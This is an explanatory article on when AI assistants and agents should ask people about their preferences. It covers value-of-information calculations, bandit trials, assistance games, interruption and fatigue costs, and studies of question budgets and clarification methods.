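# The costs and ethics of asking people for their preferences in AI systems

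## The basic ideas behind asking people for their preferences

One way AI systems learn what people want is by asking. A query is a request from an AI system, or the company that develops it, for a person to state or reveal a preference. The respondent is the person who receives the request. "Which of these two answers is better?" is a query, and so is "Shall I send this email now?" Good answers make the system more useful to the respondent or to other people, but each query takes the respondent's time and attention, and some also reduce their privacy. The theory of when a query is worthwhile comes from decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), computer science, and the statistics of clinical trials.

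Suppose an AI assistant is booking a trip and must pick a seat, but the user has never told it whether they prefer the aisle or the window. The assistant can guess, which is easy but may leave the user uncomfortable all night. It can look through old bookings and messages, which takes none of the user's time. But the user may not have expected it to read those files, and an aisle seat they booked last time may have been the only one left. Or it can ask, which will probably settle the matter but will interrupt the user. How bad a wrong guess is depends on what happens afterwards. If the airline lets passengers change seats for free, guessing and waiting for a complaint may be better than asking.

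Commercial agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) already combine records with queries. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that books travel, acts on details a person mentioned only once, and checks with the person before it sends an email or buys something. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The company said Dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already granted, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Having an account doesn't mean letting an agent make one's bookings, though. In the week of Halloween, people booked 320 million Uber rides and AI agents booked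 four, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*.

### Who answers, and in what form

A user who answers "aisle" gets an aisle seat, so the person who makes the effort to reply also gets the benefit. Paid raters, by contrast, benefit mainly from their pay. Companies pay them to compare, rate or correct AI outputs, usually responses to requests that other people wrote, and developers use the ratings to train a model for all its users. Much of this work is used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a scoring model to human judgments and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that large AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators for this purpose.

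Some queries put a user in the rater's position. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two replies to the same request and asks which is better. The user knows what they meant by the request better than any hired stranger could, but has no particular reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of all people would prefer the first reply, the user picks it with probability

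1/2 + η(*p* − 1/2).

When η = 1, the user's choices follow *p*, and when η = 0, the user picks between the two replies at random. With *p* = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the user picks the more popular reply 65% of the time. An employer can check paid raters' work by including questions with known answers, but a platform can't check users this way because they bring their own questions. A user who clicks may see a better reply this once, but most of the benefit goes to whoever uses the next version of the model.

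Two common forms of query are ratings and comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a judgment that puts a value on a single item, such as a score from 1 to 10, and a comparison as a judgment that orders two or more items, with ties allowed. It is not clear which is easier for respondents. The same paper repeats the usual assumption that people find comparisons easier than absolute scores, but *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) cites findings that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give. The latter also raises a problem with ratings, which is that one person's thumbs-up may mean "excellent" and another's "fine". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers mostly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data.

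An open question ("What matters to you in a seat?") takes more work to answer because the respondent has to compose a reply, but it can reveal a need that no list of options included, such as a child who needs the adjacent seat. A request for confirmation takes the least work. The assistant presents a finished plan and the user says yes or no, which is so quick that the user may not read the plan. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta's executives acknowledged that asking for approval of every small action can lead people to approve reflexively, which undermines the safety that the approvals should provide.

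### Prior and posterior

To choose between guessing and asking, the assistant needs a measure of how unsure it is, usually a set of probabilities. The probabilities it holds before looking at a piece of evidence are its prior, and those it holds afterwards are its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and we can see how it works just by counting people.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 travellers prefer the aisle and 40 prefer the window. The prior probability that this user prefers the aisle is then 60%. The assistant now finds one old booking, for an aisle seat. People do not always get the seat they prefer, so suppose that those who prefer the aisle end up there 80% of the time and those who prefer the window end up there 30% of the time. An aisle booking would then be found for 48 of the 60 travellers who prefer the aisle and 12 of the 40 who prefer the window. Since 48 of these 60 bookings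 belong to travellers who prefer the aisle, the posterior probability that this user prefers it is 48/60, or 80%.

The assistant then finds a second old booking, for a window seat. The prior for an aisle preference is now 80%. If the two bookings are independent given the person's preference, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the aisle and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the window. The posterior for the aisle drops to 0.16/0.30, or about 53%, so the assistant is less certain than it was before it opened any files.

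In both cases the assistant's best guess is the aisle, but the case for asking is much stronger in the second. A truthful answer would change the booking for one user in five after one record, and for nearly one in two after two records. The expected improvement in the decision is called the value of information, and the assistant has to weigh it against the burden the question places on the user.

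### Learning while choosing

Choosing a single seat is one decision, but many systems face the same kind of choice repeatedly, and each choice then produces evidence for the next. If the assistant books a hotel in the same city every month, it can return to the one the user liked (exploitation) or try another that might be better (exploration). Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, and each time gets a reward and learns about the option chosen.

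The standard illustration is medical. Donald Berry, a biostatistician who works on bandit problems, considers two treatments with unknown success rates, where every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each. The first patient has a 1/2 chance of success on either. If the treatment the first patient receives works, its expected success rate rises to 2/3, and the second patient should get it too. If it fails, its expected rate falls to 1/3, and the second patient should get the untried treatment, whose expected rate is still 1/2. Averaged over the two cases, the second patient's chance of success is 7/12, higher than the first patient's 1/2.

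In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) considers a case in which the first treatment works once and then fails once. Its expected success rate is then 1/2, the same as the untried treatment's, so the third patient has no reason to prefer either. But trying the new treatment on the third patient gives the fourth a 7/12 chance of success, about 58%, compared with 55% if the third patient gets the familiar one. We learn more from one result about an untried treatment than about one that already has two results. Here the third patient loses nothing by providing that information, but the option that is best for the current person is often not the one we would learn the most from.

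Regret is the total loss from not knowing which option is best, compared with always choosing that option. In Berry's problem, a doctor who knew the better treatment from the start would succeed with two-thirds of patients on average, while one who ignored the accumulating results would succeed with half. For 100 patients, Berry puts the success rate of the best possible strategy without that knowledge at 64.9%. Ignoring the results therefore means a regret of about 17 successes per 100 patients, and the best strategy reduces it to less than two.

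### What trials and asking agents have in common

Most clinical trials work differently. A randomized trial assigns participants to treatments by chance, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck, and researchers can attribute a clear difference in outcomes to the treatment. Under equal randomization, each treatment keeps the same fixed probability throughout the trial, whatever the early results look like. As *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* points out, if a trial compares *K* treatments and one of them is best, then on average (*K* − 1)/*K* of the participants get a worse one. That is half of them with two treatments and three-quarters with four.

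Trialists accept that some patients will receive the worse treatment because the purpose of a trial is to gain knowledge that helps later patients. Berry argues that treating patients in the trial effectively matters just as much as treating those who fall ill afterwards. Response-adaptive randomization, which shifts the odds of assignment toward the better-performing treatment as results arrive, is meant to serve both current and future patients, though very unequal treatment groups can weaken the statistical conclusions.

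The designer of an asking agent has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the assistant puts the seat question to its first thousand users and uses their answers to predict the preferences of the next million. The first thousand spend time answering so that the next million can benefit. Or suppose the designer tries an unusual default on some users to see whether they object. Those users bear an exploration cost, the loss that falls on people who receive a less certain or worse option so that the system can learn. The stakes are far lower than in medicine. The right answer can also differ from person to person, since two travellers may want different seats, whereas Berry's simple model assumes that a treatment has the same success rate for everybody.

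### Why an agent would ask at all

In what researchers now call the assistance game, an agent's goal is to serve a human's preferences, but it does not know what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. The payoff depends on a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. The human observes θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it and updates as it watches the human act. The robot gets a higher payoff when it knows more about θ, so it has a reason to learn even if nobody programs curiosity into it separately. An agent with a fixed goal, by contrast, has no reason to ask what its goal should be. For example, the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol on a coffee machine does because it wants to get coffee for the human, not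 for itself.

In their worked example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and a robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Without evidence about θ, the robot's best choice is 50 of each, for an expected payoff of 50. If the robot expects the person to make two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and it sees two staples, its posterior is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected payoff of 75.

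The example also shows why a person might make an effort to be informative. Someone with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00, so two staples is the better choice for the first round alone. But in the best joint strategy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, a robot that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. By choosing one of each, the person gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. Similarly, a worthwhile query takes a small effort from the respondent and leads to a larger improvement in what the agent does.

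The 2016 model assumes one human with fixed preferences and has no separate term for the burden of a question. Its optimal solution requires both players to follow a coordinated plan, which its creators concede is infeasible in reality. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to agents that converse in ordinary language and adds the missing term. Its payoff is the value of the result minus a penalty for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change between rounds and measures the regret of the human and the assistant as a pair.

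The assumption of a shared payoff matters most for the ethics. It fits the example of the traveller and the seat fairly well, where the only decision is whether to ask. It fits a paid rater badly, because the rater does the work and other people benefit from the improved model. When answers serve people other than the respondent, the developer also has to decide whom to ask, since asking a few people may spare many others the same question. The developer then has to decide what it owes those few people in return.

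## What a question costs the person who answers it

Before deciding whom to ask, a developer needs to estimate how much of a burden the question will be. For most travellers, answering "Aisle or window?" takes a few seconds. The question is more of a burden if it interrupts their concentration, if the assistant phrases it in airline codes, or if they answered it last week. A traveller who wants the aisle for a medical reason may also have to reveal something private, and may find the subject upsetting. The query cost includes all these burdens, measured in the same units as the benefit of a better booking, so that an agent can compare the two.

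### Interruptions

The time it takes to answer is the easiest part of the burden to measure, and often the smallest. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University interrupted people on screen during a seven-step computer task. Even after a five-second interruption, people took longer than usual on the next step because they first had to work out where they had been (Medical Xpress, *Now where was I again?*, 2009).

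Losing one's place doesn't always slow down the whole job, though. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager with a backlog of email. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, 12 emails took them 22.8 minutes without interruptions and about 20.5 minutes with them. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly less. Mark and colleagues think people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. But participants' stress ratings also rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. A developer who looked only at completion times would miss these effects and conclude that interruptions help.

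Whether the supervisor asked about human resources or about hot dogs for the company party made no significant difference to speed. The experiment therefore gives no support for expecting an agent's questions to do less harm than random ones, even though an agent usually asks about the task the user gave it. However, the participants had to answer their supervisor at once, while a user can often leave an agent's question for later.

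For programmers, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after an interruption to a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. At that rate, a ten-second question could take up half an hour of a developer's time. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study in which 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times as often when these came at a moment they found appropriate. Timing accounted for 40% of the variation in what they accepted. The study was small and measured acceptance rather than lost time.

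Saving all the questions for the end avoids the interruption, but then people have to remember what they were doing. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people put away household objects while wearing smart glasses, so that a robot could learn whose mug was whose and where it belonged. The robot asked its questions during the tidying in one round and afterwards in another. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the burden of interruption at 3.2 for questions during the task and 2.3 for questions after it. The evidence for this difference is weak, since a comparison of all three rounds in the experiment found no significant effect. The difference was clearer for the need to reconstruct what they had been doing, which participants rated at 3.6 during the task and 5.3 after it. Eleven of the 18 most liked being asked during the task.

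In the remaining round the robot asked nothing, and participants had to decide what to teach it. They rated the burden of working out what it still needed to know at 4.7, compared with less than 3 when it asked. So an agent that stays silent can also make work for its user. Professional developers also seem to welcome some interruptions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 57% of those surveyed wanted a coding agent to stop and ask when their request was unclear, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing code that was critical, security-sensitive or in live use.

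### Effort, and what happens after the answer

Easy questions seem to take little effort to answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers. Only 17% of this group agreed that answering was extra effort.

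People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds on average reviewing the assistant's recommendation, while the others spent 81 seconds. Some of the time was saved because the recommendations now fitted their preferences, so they asked for fewer changes to suit their taste. But Zheng and colleagues had planted a mistake in two of every three recommendations, and people accepted 52% of the flawed ones unchanged after answering questions, compared with 39% when the assistant had asked nothing. They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant asks whether the user wants to install a lock themselves, follows the answer, but recommends a lock that arrives a week too late.

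We can't tell from the experiment whether people relaxed because the assistant had asked them a question or because its recommendation suited them better. Either way, a user who ends up with the wrong lock after the exchange is worse off in a way they would never report as effort.

### Many questions

Most of what we know about tired respondents comes from surveys. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) randomized the order of questions in interviews that lasted two to three hours, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. An extra hour of interviewing raised the probability that a respondent skipped a question by 10 to 64%. It also lowered reported spending on food by 25%, because people skipped more items. In rural Ghana, *Are we done yet?* varied the order in which interviewers asked about each household member's work. Moving a person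 back by one place reduced the number of activities reported for them by 2.2%. The average reduction was 7.9%, and it was larger for women and young people.

These results apply better to paid raters than to users, few of whom would put up with a three-hour interview from an assistant. Users are more likely to get short questions repeatedly. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 706 adults answered up to 42 short questionnaires in a week, and their response times fell by 32%. Practice alone could explain the faster responses, but in another week-long study the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8%. In some studies, though not all, people also begin to ignore prompts. More frequent questions feel more burdensome too. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*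 cites an experiment that randomly assigned people with pain conditions to 3, 6 or 12 questionnaires a day, and burden was higher in the groups given more.

Fatigue therefore leaves the respondent worse off and gives the agent less careful answers. A tenth question is probably more of a burden than the first, and the agent probably learns less from it.

### Private and painful subjects

A shopper who asks an assistant to find milk may have to mention a dietary restriction, which can reveal an illness or a religion. The answer takes a second to type, but the company may keep it for years. People can also disclose information before they are asked anything. The system that Hu and colleagues built had to monitor the room through the participant's glasses so that it could ask about a mug at the right moment.

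A short, clear question can also be painful to answer. Suppose an airline's agent asks a passenger why they are cancelling, and the reason is a death in the family. Refusing to answer also takes some effort, and may make the passenger seem to have something to hide. Some paid raters face more severe distress because their job is to read disturbing material. Response times and ratings of effort are poor measures of these harms.

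### A formula for user attention

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, put several of these costs into one number, which they call the user-attention cost. It covers optional questions only. An identity check that company policy requires, for example, is free. Each optional question costs

1 + *e* + *w*, where *e* = 1 − readability/20 and *w* = 1 − question value/10.

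The 1 stands for the interruption. The term *e* is for the effort of understanding the message, and *w* is for having to answer a question that the agent didn't need to ask. A language model judge scores each message for readability, up to 20, and question value, up to 10. Readability is high if the message is short and asks for one clear thing without jargon. Question value is high only if the task depends on the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent could not have found it in the conversation or with its own tools. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so an agent gets no credit for a lucky guess.

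A question with a readability of 15 and a value of 8 has *e* = 0.25 and *w* = 0.2, so it costs 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45 units. A muddled question that the agent could mostly have answered for itself, with a readability of 10 and a value of 2, costs 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 units. Every question costs between 1 and 3 units, and the cost of a conversation is the sum over its questions.

To put this cost in the same units as the benefit, Zhang and colleagues use a number λ, the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. As an illustration, they set λ at 3 points on a 100-point reward scale, which gives the first question above a query cost of about 4.4 points and the second 6.9. λ has no single correct value because people differ in how much they value their attention.

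As a test of the formula, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations between an agent and a simulated user and, without knowing the scores, said which of each pair was more tiring. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time, leaving out ties. Question value accounted for nearly all of this agreement. Ranking the pairs by value alone gave 74% agreement, while readability alone and the number of words in the questions each gave 57%, not much better than chance. In the 60 pairs where the number of questions differed, the annotators judged the conversation with more questions to be more tiring only 62.5% of the time, so counting questions is a rather poor way to measure burden.

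This result is encouraging, but the test was narrow. It had only two annotators, and they were reading other people's conversations rather than trying to get a refund. It was also unlikely to detect an effect of readability. Zhang and colleagues chose equal-count pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit, and within a pair the value surcharge typically differed by 0.70 and the readability surcharge by only 0.10. The pairs were also of similar length, so the study provides little evidence about very long conversations.

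Zhang and colleagues gave the two penalties equal weight before they collected any human judgments. The annotators' agreement is therefore a fair test of the formula, since nobody had adjusted it to fit their judgments. But the annotators only ranked conversations, so their answers can't show that a clear but useless question, at 2 units, is twice as bad as a clear and useful one.

More seriously, the formula assigns the same cost to a user's fifth question as to the first, despite the evidence on fatigue, and the same cost whether the user is waiting at the screen or deep in other work. It also has no term for privacy or distress. "Do you have a medical condition that affects what you can eat?" is easy to read, and an agent buying food might need the answer. If the question got full marks on both scores, its cost would be 1 unit, the lowest possible.

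### Limiting the number of questions

An interruption budget is a fixed limit on the optional questions an agent may ask during one task. After the agent reaches the limit, the system blocks further optional questions and instructs it to continue with the information it has. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of one, two and three questions with eight language models on customer-service tasks in retail, airline, telecom and online shopping settings. Another language model played the customers, who began with a vague request and revealed details only when asked. Without a budget, agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per task.

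| Optional questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward (0–100) | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is a fairer measure than the fourth of what users lose when questions are limited. Agents that asked nothing already earned 35.4 points, and asking without a limit added only 14. Agents limited to one question lost about half of that gain. The fourth column makes this loss look small because it includes the points agents earned without asking.

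Whether the budget is worth the lost reward depends on λ. Compared with no limit, a budget of three questions reduced attention use by 1.58 units per task and reward by 2.8 points, or about 1.8 points per unit. Unlimited asking gained 3.2 points per unit on average, so the extra questions added much less reward per unit of attention than the average question. The budget is better only for users who would give up more than about 1.8 points of reward to avoid using one unit of attention.

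The savings also depend on what counts as a question. Agents made more than three policy-required requests per task, such as identity checks, and budgets did not reduce them. If these requests are also counted, as one unit each, the savings from budgets shrink from 36–73% to 17–38%. Agents can also put several questions into one message, which counts only once. With a budget of one, 64% of their optional messages contained more than one question, compared with 53% without a limit. This may be why a single message kept 93% of the gain from asking in the shopping task, where an agent can ask about size, colour and price together, but only 20–35% in the other three tasks.

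One question budget doesn't suit every model. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9. With λ at 3 points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a budget of two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. The agents that need the fewest questions get the largest budgets because their questions are the ones worth answering. Budgets worked less well outside customer service. On research tasks, where the user held back clues about the thing they were looking for, budgets of one to eight questions saved only 16% of the attention cost and lost 3.1 points of reward.

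### Choosing which questions to drop

A developer could tell the agent to ask fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt saying that every question takes the user's time and attention, and that the agent should ask only when it could not proceed otherwise. This cut the attention cost by 16%, and the average number of questions fell only from 2.84 to 2.43. The prompt left each decision to the same model that had been asking too much, and nothing prevented it from continuing to ask. The gain from asking fell by about as much as the cost, so users got no more for each unit of attention than before.

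They also built a gate meant to estimate each question's value of information. The gate listed possible interpretations of what the user wanted, gave each a probability, and predicted how much an answer would raise the probability of the leading one. The agent could ask if the predicted rise was greater than 0.27. The gate increased the attention cost by 4%.

One reason was that the threshold was too easy to pass, since 82% of the best candidate questions exceeded it. Confirmations and suggestions also bypassed the gate, and in the customer-service conversations the agent could still ask a question that the gate had repeatedly rejected. The gate also measured how much more certain an answer would make the agent, which was the wrong thing to measure. An answer can make an agent much more certain about something that doesn't affect the result or that it could have looked up. Among the questions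 the gate approved, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's scores for question value.

In a follow-up with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues tried stricter enforcement by combining the gate with a hard budget. The agents asked as many questions as they did with the budget alone, but the questions scored 8.8 points lower for value on a 100-point scale, and the agents earned 4.6 fewer points of reward for the same demand on people's attention. This is evidence against one adaptation of the method, which used crude estimates, but the general principle could still be sound.

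The last design, which remembers the user's earlier answers, worked better. The agent drafts a question, and a second call to the same model approves it, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it. This reviewer can read a memory containing the user's replies word for word, a summary of progress, and links to the evidence. At the same budget, this design cut the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. The agents dropped 20% of the questions that scored 4 or less for value, but only 5% of those that scored 8 or more.

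Without the memory, the same kind of review dropped good and bad questions alike, and did slightly worse than a plain budget at equal cost. A reviewer can't recognise a repeated question if it can no longer see the first answer. On telecom tasks, 36% of GPT-6-Astra's questions about the customer's phone line were repeats with review alone, compared with 1% with memory.

How much users gain from this is less certain. A second judge, from a different company, found a much smaller improvement in question value that could be due to chance, although its ratings also matched those of human annotators less closely. The result also depends on how the simulated customers behave. With GPT-6-Astra limited to one question, memory and review raised reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmark's original,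 less guarded instructions. Nobody knows which version is closer to how real customers behave.

### Asking too little

In the shopping task, a simulated shopper might open with "Find me milks & creams" and keep the dietary requirements, package size and price limit private. Shoppers held back an average of 7.1 requirements each. Agents that could ask as much as they liked sent 1.3 optional messages per task and learned 31% of the requirements. These agents asked too little, so a tighter limit on questions would not have helped them.

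A low attention cost can hide this problem, because an agent that never asks has a cost of zero. A high score for question value can hide it too, because the score covers only the questions the agent asked. In the shopping task, memory and review raised the average value of questions but reduced the share of requirements learned, which was 2.9 percentage points lower than under a plain budget with the same number of questions. The reviewer had treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, it blocked a question about waist size when the shop listed four sizes, although the list didn't show which one the shopper wore. Almost 95% of the questions it blocked in this task were about something the shopper had held back.

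Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to give a reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the shopper or a tool result that contained the answer. In tests with three GPT models, the share of requirements learned rose from 28% to 33%, and reward rose by 5.2 points. The agents asked more questions and the attention cost rose, but shoppers were still better off at λ = 3 points. In development runs on retail tasks, reward fell by 9.4 points with the same rule, though there were so few tasks that the drop could have been chance. Zhang and colleagues kept the rule only for shopping.

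## Deciding whether one question is worth asking

Even with an interruption budget, an agent has to decide whether a particular question is worth asking. It should ask if the value of information is greater than the query cost, a rule decision theorists have had since at least 1961, when Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*.

### Working out what an answer is worth

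Suppose an agent has a probability for each thing the user might want, and a score for how well each possible action would suit each of those wants. An action's expected score is the average of its scores, weighted by the probabilities. Call the highest expected score available at the moment *V*(now). For each answer *y* that the user might give, the agent works out its posterior, picks the best action again, and gets a new highest expected score, *V*(*y*). It can't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it averages these scores, weighting each by the probability *p*(*y*) of hearing that answer. The value of information is

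Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*y*) − *V*(now).

In the seat example, suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the user prefers the aisle. The right seat scores 10 points and the wrong seat scores 0, so booking the aisle now has an expected score of 7. If the assistant asks first and the user always answers correctly, it will book the right seat and score 10. The question is therefore worth 3 points, and the assistant should ask if the query cost is below 3.

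People sometimes misread a question or tap the wrong button. Suppose 90% of answers are right, whichever seat the user prefers. Of every 100 users, 70 prefer the aisle and 63 of them say "aisle", while 30 prefer the window and 27 say "window". The assistant books the right seat for 90 users by following their answers. The expected score is 9, so the question is worth only 2 points. If just 70% of answers were right, the question would be worth nothing. Of the 42 users who said "window", 21 would prefer the aisle, so the assistant would do equally well by booking the aisle for everyone.

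An answer is worth something only if it could change what the agent does. Its value also depends on the stakes. If the right seat scored 1 point instead of 10, a perfect answer would be worth 0.3 points.

On average, an answer can't be worth less than nothing, because the agent could always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for agents that update by Bayes' rule, predict answers with the right probabilities, and have the same actions available before and after the answer. A real agent may have the wrong probabilities, in which case an answer can mislead it.

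In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates those probabilities as if the user had given that answer. It asks the question whose value minus cost is highest, and acts once no question's value exceeds its cost. All the questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, which keeps the number of possible answers manageable.

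Dong and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, predicting which flight a user would choose, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis scored 10 points and a correct animal 1, so it was worth asking more questions to get a diagnosis right. They compared the rule with simpler policies, such as always asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives combined scores on the animal and disease tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, after deducting points for the questions asked.

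| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

The comparison favoured the alternatives because Dong and colleagues tried nine settings and kept the best one at each cost, while the rule had no settings to adjust. Even so, the rule's losses at high costs are a concern. At a cost of 0.20, it scored below 0, which is what an agent that asked nothing scored, so the cost of its questions exceeded their benefit. An agent with accurate estimates would not lose points this way on average, so the model probably overestimated what the answers were worth.

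### When the user can correct a mistake

The calculation changes if the user can correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant books the aisle without asking, and a user who wanted the window changes the seat, which takes off 1.5 points. Booking without asking is then worth 10 points for the 70% of users who want the aisle and 8.5 for the other 30%, or 9.55 on average. Asking first takes off 1 point for everyone, leaving 9. The assistant should therefore book the aisle and let the user change it.

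If answers are always right, asking is better only when its burden is less than the chance of a mistake multiplied by the burden of correcting one. Here that product is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. Even if the assistant had no idea which seat the user preferred, the product would be only 0.75, so it should still guess.

But users have to notice the mistake. If they notice fewer than about 78% of wrong bookings, and unnoticed ones score 0, asking becomes the better choice again. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, when the assistant had asked no questions, people accepted 39% of flawed recommendations unchanged. If users missed wrong seats that often, acting would be worth about 8.6 points, less than the 9 from asking. A wrong seat may be easier to spot than the mistakes in that experiment, though some users won't look at the booking until they reach the airport.

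REVOIR, a method developed by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, takes corrections into account. A language model proposes and weights several interpretations of a request. It then simulates how the user would answer a possible question under each interpretation, and how they would correct the agent if it acted at once. The agent asks only if asking has the higher expected value after costs. In the tests with corrections, REVOIR set the chance of a correction at one minus the weight of the leading interpretation, which would be 30% in the seat example. This assumes that users notice mistakes.

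The tests used ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR needed 3.6 clarifications per conversation on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, counting both questions and corrections. A variant designed to reduce uncertainty rather than improve the result needed 6.9, for almost the same correctness (0.58 out of 1, compared with REVOIR's 0.57). Allowing corrections lowered the total number of clarifications for REVOIR but raised it for the other methods.

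In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked, but it had learned from examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it did about as well as that agent while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

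Letting a model reason for longer did not have the same effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", it asked for very few clarifications. They think it spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer rather than on considering whether to ask. The tests used a simulated user instead of real ones, although in 72 of 89 cases human annotators agreed with it about whether to accept an answer.

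### Choosing the question

An agent can value a question in points only if it knows how the answer would affect the score of each action. A robot that is learning how fast to move around someone's kitchen doesn't yet know which decisions it will face. Researchers therefore often choose questions by how much the answers would reduce the robot's uncertainty.

One way to choose a question is volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the preferences a person might have. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that the most informative question by this measure can be too hard to answer. If the ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, that question is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

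They also proved that a question with two identical options is optimal under volume removal. The person has to pick at random, so every possible preference has a 50% chance of leading to that pick. The calculation therefore halves the weight of every preference, which counts as removing half the volume. But the relative likelihoods of the preferences don't change, so the robot learns nothing.

Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead. For a question with two options, it equals the robot's uncertainty about which one the person will pick, minus the person's own uncertainty when picking. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and an even chance between two options is 1 bit. If the options are 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the robot can't predict the answer, but the person is just as unsure, so the gain is close to 1 − 1 = 0. If the options are clearly different, and half of all people would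 definitely choose one and half the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If people pick the option they prefer only 90% of the time, the gain falls to 0.53 bits.

Participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer in experiments with 15 people using simulations and 12 using a real robot. The simulation participants also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

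Bıyık and colleagues also worked out that the robot should stop asking when every question's information gain is less than its cost. Planning several questions ahead would not change this decision, because answers can overlap in what they reveal, so a series of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone.

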